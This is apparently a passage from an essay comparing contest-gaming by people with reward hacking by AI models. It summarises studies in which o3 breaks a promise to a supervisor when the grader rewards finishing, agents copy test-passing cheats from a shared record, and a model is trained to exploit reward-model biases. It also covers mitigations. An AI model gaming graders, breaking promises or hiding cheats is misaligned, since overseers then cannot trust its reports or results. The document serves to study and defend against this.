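A model that tries to do good work and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing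 the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
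|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the later stage, the model's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions again sided with the grader more than earlier ones did when users or OpenAI's leadership preferred a different style, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others.

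These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe a model that the public could use. The figures also come from one training run, and the invented documents may have influenced the model in unintended ways. For example, both copies of the early version broke the promise less often after reading the documents, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

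A test with a different model supports the same conclusion. When the researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average shift toward the grader's preferences grew from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning one way to game a grader seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and can read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads in such teams. The agents solved programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An agent could accept the failure, report the test, or break the instructions by writing special code to pass it.

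When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Vaid found the same effect in every other OpenAI model tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

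Catching cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Part of the reason may be that the record showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, as long as nobody had accepted the cheat. Without a warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning that named the faulty test cut this to 12 agents, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

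These agents only needed to read the shared record, whereas a collusion ring needs a secret agreement. They resemble Hutchens, who studied the transcripts of earlier Loebner contests to learn what worked. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest agents had no way to pass, so the experiments can't tell us how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

### How does a model differ from a contestant?

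Contestants usually game judges deliberately. The programmers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman had a reason for every detail of its persona as a 13-year-old from Ukraine. A flattering chatbot may have no such plan, because training can produce flattery by reinforcing the answers that people liked. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can consistently earn high rewards without any internal idea of reward. The comparison can still apply to such a model, since contestants can also game a judge without planning to.

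Intent helps predict what a model will do next. A habit of flattery should persist whatever the grader rewards, while a model that works out what its grader rewards will change its behavior when the grader changes, as the late version of o3 did. Intent also affects which rules work. The threat of a ban can deter an author who thinks ahead, but it won't change habitual behavior. Removing the reward for gaming works in both cases, because training doesn't reinforce unrewarded behavior.

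Training also makes far more attempts than any contestant. Meta tested 27 variants on Arena, each of which needed many votes, whereas a reward model can score an enormous number of answers at little cost. But luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of 27 equal entries scores above its true quality by about two standard errors on average, and the best of 60,000 by only a little over four. It matters more that training builds on its successes. Best-of-N selection always draws from the same original model, but each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, d² grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts in best-of-N selection and with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning.

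The reward model that judges answers in training also repeats its mistakes. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, it will do so in every round until somebody corrects it. Arena's visitors share some tastes, but many of their individual errors cancel out. For both reasons, a model can probably exploit its judge more thoroughly than people do in contests.

An AI developer has powers that no contest organizer has. Højmark and colleagues could give two copies of the same model opposite beliefs and compare the results, which nobody can do with the author of a paper. A developer can also start again with a fresh copy. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39%.

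Developers can also look inside a model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model without knowing that Anthropic had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models. Three teams discovered this. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its training data or internal workings, which is roughly the position of a conference that sees only the papers. But an objective that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own model.

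Retraining seems to help. Arena's index shows improvement between generations, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But Højmark and colleagues warn that retraining has nothing to penalize when a model correctly predicts what the grader rewards, because the model gets full marks.

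Retesting can fail too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. After discarding the attempts in which the model had cheated, METR had no data for several of the most informative tasks. The estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider it robust.

Developers also have a conflict of interest that most conference organizers don't, because they set the rules, train the model being judged and profit if the public likes it. OpenAI's decision to trust its user tests over its expert testers was an honest mistake as far as anyone knows, but it also let the company release its product on time.

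### Which rules carry over to training?

The machine translation contest used human annotators to check systems that might have learned to score well on automatic metrics. Developers can do the same in training by keeping one judge out of the process and using it only to check the results. Gao and colleagues could see quality fall only because they had such a judge. It needs to have different weaknesses from the judge used in training, but OpenAI's trial users had the same ones. A copy of the model would be a poor choice, since Arena found that AI judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick them.

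Checking the work instead of the report carries over to AI models even better. In the debate experiments, software verified the debaters' quotations from the story. An agent leaves a detailed record of its actions, so a developer can check many of its claims automatically, as Tosato did, while no conference has a comparable record of how authors did their research. Arena has also had AI agents judge an application by using it instead of only looking at it. Training a model on those verdicts alone raised its Arena score by 50 points.

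Style control is less dependable in training than on a leaderboard. A leaderboard only has to remove the advantage of length from a fixed set of votes, but training can push the model toward another feature that the judge overrates. This may be why quality still fell in the 2024 study despite the length correction.

Limiting the number of entries makes little sense in training, which consists of many attempts. The nearest equivalent is to stop training sooner. Gao and colleagues found that a common safeguard, penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behavior, had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Either way, the developer needs a reliable judge to know when to stop.

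Some rules address an incentive that AI models may not have. The partition method removes a reviewer's reason to mark down rivals, but an AI judge may prefer its own style without gaining anything from it. In that case, splitting the models into groups would help only by keeping them from judging their own work.

Publishing votes and reviews lets outsiders check a contest, and publishing the record of an agent's work would let them check that too. But publishing records needs more care with agents than with people, because Vaid's agents copied cheats from the record, even cheats that were marked as rejected. Developers could give human auditors the full record and remove the cheats from the version that other agents read.
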